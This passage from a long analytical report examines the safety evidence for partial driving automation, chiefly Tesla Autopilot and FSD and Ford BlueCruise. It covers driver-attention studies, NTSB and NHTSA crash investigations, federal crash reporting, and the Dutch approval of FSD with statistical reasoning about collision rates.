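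Later in the trial, the Volvo drivers were more likely to be using a phone or the car's controls with Pilot Assist on than they had been earlier, or than when driving by hand. But there were only ten drivers, so one or two unusual people could change the result.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues have since extended the trial in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes three groups, 29 people in all, who drove 2017 Volvo S90s. One group used the original software, another drove after Volvo had improved the lane centering, and the third drove after Volvo had also improved the reminders to pay attention.

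All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with Pilot Assist on than without it. In the first two groups, these activities increased during the second half of the month. In the group with the improved reminders, they stayed level but took up more than 30% of the time with the system on. The better reminders might have stopped the increase, or these drivers might have been distracted from the start. The team had begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, so the groups aren't strictly comparable, and Reagan did not credit or blame the software.

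Drivers could also be postponing distractions until the system is on. Suppose someone eats a sandwich on the drive home every day and, after getting Pilot Assist, waits until it is on to eat. Distraction rises with the system on and falls in manual driving, but the total stays the same. If eating is less dangerous with the system on, the driver is safer. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare total distraction across all driving in cars with and without the system.

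*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, followed drivers for six to eight weeks and had a more favourable result. It found no significant rise in fatigue when people used the automation, and drivers tended to take control themselves when the driving became demanding. The evidence that partial automation makes people sleepy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes them look away from the road.

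### Learning the warnings

IIHS and MIT also lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 drivers, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel but did not yet use the cabin camera.

The warnings began with a silent on-screen request to turn the wheel slightly, then added tones, and ended in a lockout, in which the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

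In a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings went beyond the silent first stage. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

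Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues think drivers had learned how long they could stop paying attention before the car escalated its warnings, rather than simply learning to respond as the car asked. They base this on the fact that drivers also spent more time looking away and doing other things around each warning as the weeks went by.

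Their interpretation fits the data, but the team coded drivers' behaviour only during warnings and for ten seconds before and after. Warnings are more likely when someone isn't driving properly, and the data don't show how attentive these people were during the many miles without one. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure, since several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one.

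If half the alerts seem pointless because the driver is already holding the wheel, the driver may also learn to move the wheel just to silence them, without looking up. Bainbridge had noticed something similar in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

### Tesla's evidence of alert drivers

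None of these road studies covers FSD (Supervised) as Tesla sells it now, with a camera that monitors the driver. Tesla's own evidence, published in the European dossier, points to the opposite conclusion.

In North America in 2025, Tesla's monitoring system recorded 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million highway miles on FSD and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving. The rate was two-thirds lower on FSD, at 0.44 events per thousand miles compared with 1.34 in manual driving.

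Chance is not a plausible explanation. Tesla's calculation treats every event as independent, but one tired driver may set off several in a row. Even if events came in bursts of ten, the true ratio would still lie between about 0.26 and 0.43.

The choice of miles is a more serious concern. The fatigue study includes about 0.13% of the 1.206 billion highway miles that cars drove on FSD in the first ten months of 2025, and about 0.02% of the manual highway miles. Tesla doesn't explain how it chose either sample or why it sampled FSD at seven times the rate of manual driving. If more of the manual miles came from long night drives, for instance, the comparison would make FSD look better than it is.

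Tesla's drowsiness warning may also have different signs to detect when the software steers than when the driver does. Tesla says the warning looks for "fatigued driving patterns". If those include weaving within the lane, a tired driver on FSD won't show that sign, because the software is steering. Tesla could address this by publishing the results for eye closure alone.

Still, the finding could be real. Steering for hours is tiring, and a driver who does less of it may stay fresher. It is also consistent with the result from Cooper and colleagues, who found no extra fatigue with automation. But it is weak evidence about distraction, since a driver absorbed in a phone is awake and would not count as fatigued.

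Tesla measured distraction by counting warnings before lane changes. In about 513 million lane changes on FSD between October and December 2025, the car had prompted the driver to look at the road within the previous seven seconds in 0.6% of cases, or 2.5% with prompts to hold the wheel included. Tesla calls this evidence of high attentiveness. The percentages are small, but 0.6% is still about 3 million lane changes, and there is no comparison with manual driving. The count also depends on what triggers a warning, so a glance away that is too short to trigger one counts as attention.

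The dossier's best direct evidence on gaze comes from Tesla's engineering cars in Europe. The cabin camera recorded where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes, 16,013 of them on FSD. Tesla then worked out how often the driver made at least one relevant check:

| Direction of lane change | Manual driving | FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| Right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

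Tesla considers this "strong evidence against overreliance". The drivers were employees whom Tesla had trained to test the system, so it is good evidence that people can supervise FSD attentively when that is their job. Ordinary customers have neither that training nor that job. Tesla says customers on accompanied demonstration drives gave consistent results, but people probably behave better with a Tesla employee beside them than on their hundredth trip to work.

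The definition of a check also matters. Tesla counts looks at the mirrors, the side windows and the car's screen, but Morando and colleagues classed glances at roughly the screen's location as unrelated to driving. Either could be right for a given glance, because the screen in a Model 3 shows both the speed and the entertainment. On FSD it also shows what the car is about to do, which gives drivers more reason to look at it, but they still need to check their blind spots. Tesla could settle the matter by reporting how many drivers looked at a mirror or window.

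A lane change is also easy to supervise, because the indicator comes on and the driver knows what the car will do next. Bainbridge's argument is about the long stretches when nothing seems to need attention, and Tesla's gaze study doesn't cover those.

### Drivers filmed asleep

In September 2026, NBC News reported finding 43 videos of Tesla owners who appeared to be asleep or distracted at the wheel, 17 of them posted in 2026. It also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, quotes one owner who admitted to sleeping while the system drove: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

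That driver describes what the complacency researchers predicted. But 43 videos can't show how common the behaviour is, because Americans drove close to 2 billion miles on FSD last year and people don't film drivers who are paying attention.

Comparing the number with ordinary cars would also be misleading. A driver who falls asleep in an ordinary car usually wakes up or leaves the road within seconds, so there is little to film. A Tesla can keep driving, which gives someone in the next lane time to film. The videos therefore show that Tesla's monitoring sometimes fails to wake or stop a sleeping driver, but also that the car may keep some people alive who would otherwise have crashed.

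Whether FSD reduces or increases the danger from drivers sleeping at the wheel depends on how many of them would have slept anyway. It probably makes someone who dozes off against their will safer, but it creates a new risk when someone plans to sleep because it is on.

Tesla's own messages may encourage tired drivers to misuse FSD. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, wrote to the transport secretary about videos of sleeping drivers and objected to a prompt that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". He gave the department until 30 September to answer five questions, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. Switching FSD on may be sensible for a tired driver miles from the next exit, but the prompt does harm if it persuades people to keep driving when they would otherwise have stopped to rest.

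### Whether better monitoring would help

IIHS thinks carmakers could do much more. In March 2024 it rated 14 partial automation systems on how well they check that drivers are paying attention and how firmly they respond if not. Only one system, from Lexus, was rated acceptable, and Tesla's rating was poor (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*). That rating is more than two and a half years old, and Tesla has since come to rely more on its camera. The ratings are also based on a system's design, and IIHS has not shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

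Reminders change where people look. In the Volvo experiments, more than a third of the drivers without reminders looked away for over eight seconds at least once. In the next experiment, all 16 drivers got reminders and none looked away that long, although they had also read a fuller manual. The share of off-road glances lasting more than two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. A reminder could easily prevent a crash when the driver would otherwise be asleep or absorbed in a phone.

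Some owners deliberately defeat the monitoring, and stricter designs would stop only part of that. More importantly, monitoring can't correct an attentive driver's belief that the car will act. Suppose drivers look away 30% of the time and miss every sudden error that happens then. Suppose they also miss 28% of the errors that happen while they are watching, as in the Volvo track test. They would miss 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.28, or about half of all sudden errors. Monitoring that kept their eyes on the road all the time would cut this only to 28%. The real percentages are surely different, since the 28% comes from one staged event, but some drivers will always watch the road and still expect the car to act.

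Victor and colleagues concluded that carmakers should either build systems that don't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. Tesla, by contrast, has asked Europe to let it drop reminders to hold the wheel.

The experiments give Tesla some support there, because requiring hands on the wheel didn't reduce crashes. They give less support to education as the answer. Popa notes that Dutch owners must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on FSD. But the Volvo employees were taught for half an hour, and were even given the example of an obstacle the car wouldn't detect, and 16 of those 60 drivers still hit one.

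## Crash investigations and defect inquiries

Crash investigators study real drivers in the situation that the Volvo researchers staged on a test track. They can often use the car's logs, phone records and measurements of the road to work out, almost to the second, what the software did and how the driver responded. But they can't tell how often such crashes happen or how many others the system prevented. If partial automation caused ten fatal crashes, investigators would have the same ten wrecks to examine whether it had prevented 50 others or none.

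Two federal agencies conduct most of these investigations in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but can't force anyone to adopt them. NHTSA looks for defects across all cars of a given type and can order a recall. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and, if that raises enough concern, moves to a more thorough engineering analysis.

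### Williston and Mountain View

The crash that prompted Musk to defend early release killed Joshua Brown near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. His Model S was travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot when an oncoming truck turned left across the road. The car went under the trailer without braking.

The NTSB found in 2017 that Autopilot hadn't responded to the truck, and that Tesla's AEB at the time hadn't stopped the car because it was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for crossing traffic. Brown didn't respond either, although NHTSA estimated that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds. He had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the steering sensor had detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

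The board blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying on Autopilot so heavily that he stopped paying attention. It also blamed Autopilot's design, which let him go long periods without paying attention and use the system on a road with cross-traffic, against Tesla's advice. NHTSA had examined the crash and found no defect. Its closing report also contained the 40% claim.

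The crash that killed Walter Huang in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 began with a software error. His Model X was following another car at about 62 mph towards a point where an exit lane splits off to the left. Autopilot steered out of the lane and into the paved triangle between the two roads, which ends in a concrete barrier. With no car ahead, the cruise control accelerated towards the 75 mph Huang had set, and the car hit the barrier at about 71 mph. The car gave no collision warning, and AEB didn't brake. The sensor detected no hands on the wheel during the last six seconds.

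In 2020 the NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering error and Huang's failure to respond, which it blamed on overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also said Tesla's driver monitoring was ineffective. The highway authority had not repaired a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier, which made the impact worse.

These two crashes show the difference between deaths a system fails to prevent and deaths it causes. At Williston, another driver created the danger, and people driving by hand sometimes hit crossing trucks too. At Mountain View, Autopilot steered toward the barrier, which Huang would hardly have done himself.

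Similar crashes have happened since Brown's. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y hit the side of a turning truck. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

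After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. By 2020, all of them except Tesla had replied.

### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

Other companies' systems have similar problems. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary vehicles at night while using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered.

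In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a lit, straight interstate. The Honda may have stopped there because its driver was very drunk. There was a clear view of it from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 75 mph, and another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for a total of at most 0.4 seconds.

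BlueCruise's driver monitoring nonetheless classed him as attentive. It warns drivers only after they have looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away 96% of the time without setting off a warning. Tesla's system has different rules, but its count of warnings before lane changes could miss short glances in the same way.

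The Ford's software had little chance of saving the Honda driver. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles it has never detected moving, because at long range the sensors may mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. AEB was switched on but didn't detect a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current AEB systems that combine radar and cameras to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions. So adding radar to Tesla's cameras would not necessarily solve this problem.

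Ford's choice is defensible, since a car that brakes for bridges endangers the traffic behind it. But the owner's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit, so even a careful owner might have expected the car to brake.

In Philadelphia, a 23-year-old woman drove at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit and hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. The NTSB blamed alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The monitoring camera couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

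Speed made this crash much harder to avoid. On dry asphalt, a car braking hard needs about 25 metres to stop from 45 mph and 65 metres from 72 mph. The cruise control also ignores stopped vehicles above a certain speed, and 45 mph is below that threshold. Ford offers a cruise control that reads speed limits, but BlueCruise doesn't require it, and drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

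In its letters to Ford and the government, the NTSB (2026) asked for three main changes:

- Driver monitoring should add up short glances away from the road, recognise when a driver is looking at a phone, and warn sooner.
- The government should issue guidelines on how fast these systems may drive, based on what they can handle, and Ford should reduce how far its cruise control can exceed the limit.
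- AEB should have to be on whenever BlueCruise is. At present a driver can switch off AEB and still use BlueCruise.

Better monitoring looks the most useful of these for the San Antonio crash, where AEB was already on and the car was less than 5 mph over the limit. The speed advice fits the Philadelphia crash better. Its drawback is that drivers may abandon a system that doesn't keep up with traffic, but that matters less if the system has no proven safety benefit.

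The NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance contributed to both crashes. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, warned that regulators "cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology". Neither crash shows that BlueCruise is more dangerous than driving by hand, however; the woman in Philadelphia, for example, might have driven drunk in any car.

### NHTSA's inquiry into Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the engineering analysis, known as EA22-002, in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They happened between January 2018 and August 2023. NHTSA sorted them as follows:

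| Finding | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer, apparently without realising | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| Test version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
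| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA's concerns were with the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The figures of 956 crashes and 29 fatal crashes are therefore not counts of crashes that Autopilot caused. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse of the system played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and more than ten seconds in 19 of those. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on dry asphalt can stop in about 100 metres, so most of these 59 drivers should have had enough time. In a larger set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

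These figures can't show how often drivers fail to catch Autopilot's mistakes, because NHTSA reviewed only crashes and not the cases where a driver braked in time to avoid one. Fridman's MIT study had the opposite bias, since it looked for trouble around moments when drivers had taken over. NHTSA also didn't compare these crashes with crashes in manual driving, where people also hit things they could have seen.

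NHTSA could find a defect without showing that Autopilot raises the overall crash rate. It compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to turn on and did a lot of the driving. If a driver corrected the steering by hand, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which discouraged drivers from helping to steer. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed.

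Some drivers crashed in cars that were still holding their speed but no longer steering. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. Some of the other 12 could fall outside the five-second window Tesla uses for its collision counts.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The 14 deaths alone don't show how large the resulting risk was, because the death rate depends on how many miles drivers traveled on Autopilot. Over 10 billion miles, the rate would be one death per 714 million miles, but over 500 million miles it would be one per 36 million. NHTSA also found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's automatic reporting had missed.

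### The recall and its follow-up

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, before NHTSA had closed the inquiry. The remedy was a software update meant to improve the warnings and make it clearer whether Autosteer was on, so owners didn't have to return the cars. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), almost 99% of the cars had received it by January 2026.

NHTSA doubted that the update was enough, and on the day it closed the inquiry it opened a follow-up query, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency had found 20 crashes in cars with the update, and its own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

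Those 20 crashes came in a little over four months, or roughly five a month. In the last year of the main inquiry, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three kinds, or 18 a month. This large drop may overstate the improvement, because cars received the update gradually and crash reports often arrive late. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works.

### The inquiries into FSD

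NHTSA has separate inquiries into FSD. In October 2024 it began examining whether FSD detects when fog, glare or dust impairs its cameras' view. By the time NHTSA upgraded this to an engineering analysis in 2026, it had found nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis, EA26002, covers 3.2 million cars and could lead to a recall (Condon, 2026, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*).

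The main concern is that the car failed to tell drivers to take over. Bainbridge's point about alarms applies here, since the software can warn about poor visibility only if it detects that visibility is poor. In fog, a driver watching the road is more likely to notice the problem than one relying on software that has missed it.

NHTSA opened the other inquiry, PE25012, in October 2025 after 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using FSD. More than a dozen led to crashes or fires, and nearly two dozen people were hurt. If a car unexpectedly drives through a red light, even an attentive driver may have little time to stop it. The true number of violations is probably much higher, because few people would report one that did no harm. PE25012 began as a preliminary evaluation, so opening it didn't mean NHTSA had found a defect.

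Some inquiries end without a recall. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking covering 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Drivers had complained that their cars braked suddenly at higher speeds with nothing ahead. NHTSA said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

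### The crash in Katy

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, went straight on where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told deputies that he was using Tesla's automated technology. Three days later, *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, began with a Tesla "using an automated driving feature" hitting a home, but it added that the technology's role wasn't clear.

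Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy soon gave a different account, saying that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%" and had kept it pressed even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Tesla had an obvious interest in saying so, but NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on 15 July, confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

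Saying only that FSD was "engaged" would have been true but very misleading. Some later reports, however, went too far in the other direction. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash, but the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

It is still unclear why the driver pressed the pedal. He told police that he had passed out. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. If he did lose consciousness with his foot on the accelerator, investigators might ask whether a car should deliver full power on a street that ends at a house, even when the pedal is fully pressed. That question would concern active safety features more than how well FSD drives.

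The first reports of a 2021 crash near Spring, Texas, were also wrong. They described a Tesla with nobody in the driver's seat, but security footage showed the owner getting into that seat at the start of the trip, InsideEVs reported. The NTSB (2021) tested a similar car at the site and could turn on cruise control but not Autosteer.

### The Benavides verdict

Tesla can be held liable in court even when the driver overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. In April 2019 a man driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and had his foot on the accelerator as he reached for it, which overrode the cruise control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

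In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The jury evidently accepted that a driver can be mostly to blame while a carmaker is also responsible for a system that makes the mistake more likely. The NTSB had reasoned similarly about the Williston crash. But the verdict settles responsibility for only one crash, and the size of the award is not evidence of how often Autopilot causes or prevents others.

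### What the federal crash reports count

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving partial automation. A crash qualifies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or it involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* cites Electrek's count of 3,763 Tesla crashes, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla reported 1,043 crashes for 2025 and 826 for the first half of 2026.

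Tesla's share is large partly because its cars report many crashes automatically. Ford submitted only 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum that Ford staff monitor. The NTSB concluded that the federal data are probably incomplete. Tesla also has a very large fleet, and its owners may use automation more. However, NHTSA found in the Autopilot inquiry that automatic reporting didn't fully explain the difference between Tesla and other companies.

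The rise in Tesla's reports is ambiguous in the same way. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be 58% higher than in 2025. If miles on Autopilot and FSD double, the crash rate will have fallen by about 21%, but if they grow by only 30%, it will have risen by about 22%. The federal data don't include miles, so they can't show whether the crash rate is rising or falling. Late reports add to the uncertainty. A single revision raised Tesla's total for May 2026 from 68 to 207.

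Tesla also redacts the crash description in 99.9% of its reports, as well as the software version, saying both are confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Because of Tesla's redactions, the public can't distinguish Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes, or crashes the software caused from ones like the Katy crash, where the driver had overridden it.

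### Teslas that stopped on the freeway

The redactions matter most in fatal crashes that nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can explain. Two such crashes happened in October 2025 and came to light in 2026. In Seminole County, Florida, another vehicle hit a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4. In Mesa, Arizona, a pickup struck a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway at about 3 a.m. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports that both Tesla drivers died.

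Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports by their details. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the system in the Mesa car as "verified engaged". But the reporting order covers any use within 30 seconds of impact, so this doesn't establish that the software stopped the car. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons.

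The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, the driver may have braked, or the car may have broken down. The driver may also have fallen asleep or become ill, and the car stopped because nobody responded to its warnings. Tesla and Ford both design their cars to do this. Stopping may well be safer than continuing with an unconscious driver, but it can leave the car in a live lane at night, like the Honda in San Antonio, where an approaching car's AEB may not react to it. A system that could pull onto the hard shoulder before stopping would avoid much of this danger.

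A Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla's report lists driver assistance as engaged but redacts the details (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more fatal crashes. In these crashes, the system may have steered the car into danger, as at Mountain View, or the driver may have overridden it, as in Katy.

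Publishing the descriptions would help explain individual crashes, but crash rates can't be calculated without mileage. After Williston, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and miles driven with these systems on. In 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation, classing NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and replaced it with new ones on recording data and notifying carmakers of crashes, none of which covers mileage reporting.

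## Road tests and the dispute over approval in Europe

NHTSA began its inquiries into Autopilot and FSD after customers had crashed, because carmakers in the United States certify their own cars and the regulator checks them in use. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains that in Europe a public authority has to approve a vehicle or component before it goes on sale. This procedure, called type approval, should provide evidence about a system before the public has to share the road with it. But serious crashes are rare, so a test fleet may never encounter the faults that matter most.

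### The exemptions Tesla asked for

United Nations Regulation 171 sets the European rules for partial automation. FSD (Supervised) doesn't fully comply with it, so Tesla applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission is examining whether the system offers an equivalent level of safety. In its dossier, Tesla asked for permission for FSD to:

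- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, without reminding the driver to hold the wheel, as long as the car can monitor the driver visually
- start them even if the car has just warned the driver for inattention
- corner harder than the regulation allows
- exceed the detected speed limit to match the traffic around it.

The second request is the hardest to reconcile with supervision, because it would let the car begin a manoeuvre when it has detected signs that nobody is watching. Tesla supports the request with the low collision rates in its lane change study. Staying in a lane that is about to end can also be dangerous.

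### What RDW tested

RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months before approving it for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, lists more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with FSD. Driving that far in 3,000 hours would require averaging 600 km/h, so most of the data presumably comes from Tesla's test fleet.

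RDW says it checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. It compared FSD test cars with the most recent Teslas without FSD, so the two groups are well matched.

The difference in drivers is a bigger problem. In the European research that Tesla sent to regulators, its professional drivers supervised FSD while ordinary owners drove the comparison cars, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). If a trained driver misses 1% of the software's dangerous errors and a customer misses 10%, the customer will have ten times as many crashes from those errors.

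### Takeovers in six cities

According to Tesla's dossier, the trained drivers drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome a total of 611 times between June and November 2025. Tesla designed the routes to include many difficult situations and had not trained FSD on these routes. FSD failed a test if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or within the law.

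| Situation | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 1 in 14 |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 1 in 40 |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 1 in 94 |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 161 | 1 in 295 |
| Giving way at cycle lanes | 7,108 | 10 | 1 in 711 |

Across all 24 kinds of situation, FSD failed 2,267 of about 233,000 tests. Tesla presents this as a pass rate above 99% with no safety-critical events, but it is also an average of 3.7 failures per trip. One takeover at a junction may count as several failures, so drivers took over less often than that. Still, traffic lights alone account for more than one failure per trip.

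Most of these errors probably wouldn't have ended in a crash, and Tesla has changed the software since. But the clean record is the combined result of the software and its trained supervisors. Customers may also stop watching for the rarer errors, as in Koopman's stop sign example. FSD failed at cycle lanes only once in every 711 tests, but such a failure puts someone outside the car at risk.

### What zero collisions can prove

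Tesla reports no major or minor collisions "due to FSD performance" in its European testing. That wording could exclude collisions that Tesla blamed on someone else, although the detailed study lists zero collisions on every type of road. Tesla's summary gives the distance as 793,000 miles, but the detailed study gives 993,940 miles.

A record of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If major collisions happen independently at a true rate of *r* per million miles, the chance of having none in *n* million miles is exp(−*r* × *n*). That chance falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3, which gives a simple rule for the highest rate that is still plausible:

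95% upper bound = 3 ÷ *n*

| Driving in Europe | Million miles | Upper bound, major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Test drivers on FSD, Tesla's summary | 0.793 | 3.8 |
| Test drivers on FSD, detailed study | 0.994 | 3.0 |
| Trained drivers steering by hand | 1.954 | 1.5 |
| Dutch customers on FSD, if they had no major collisions | 14.9 | 0.2 |

European owners driving Teslas by hand with active safety features had 2,229 major collisions in 7.83 billion miles, or 0.28 per million miles. The test fleet's record is compatible with a rate 13 times as high, or about 11 times if the longer distance is right. A fleet with the owners' collision rate would have about an 80% chance of driving 793,000 miles without a major collision. Tesla's trained drivers also had no collisions when they steered by hand, over almost twice the distance.

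Tesla would need to drive about 10.5 million test miles without a major collision to show with 95% confidence that FSD has fewer than 0.28 major collisions per million miles. Even a system that halved that rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. A fair test would cover more miles and allow a few collisions.

The same rule applies to RDW's own tests. If 1,000 runs had all gone perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. But testers can stage dangerous situations repeatedly instead of waiting for them, so they can learn far more from 1,000 runs than from 1,000 ordinary trips. RDW hasn't published the results.

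### "Without any relevant incidents"

Dutch customers soon drove much further than the test fleet. RDW said that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km (14.9 million miles) on FSD "without any relevant incidents". We would expect three or four major collisions over that distance with manual driving, after adjusting for FSD's larger share of highway miles. If there were none, this would be real evidence in FSD's favour from ordinary owners, although they still chose when to switch the system on.

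However, RDW doesn't define "relevant" in its explanation. Reuters' *Dutch road authority says 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands using 'self-driving' software* (2026) gave the phrase as "serious incidents". The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, said there had been no "noteworthy incident", according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. The same article mistakenly gives the distance as 24 million miles instead of kilometres, which would make the upper bound look about 38% lower than it is.

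In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that RDW had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. This suggests an incident may count as relevant only if it gives the regulator a reason to act. If so, RDW might not count a crash it blamed on the driver, even if an airbag deployed.

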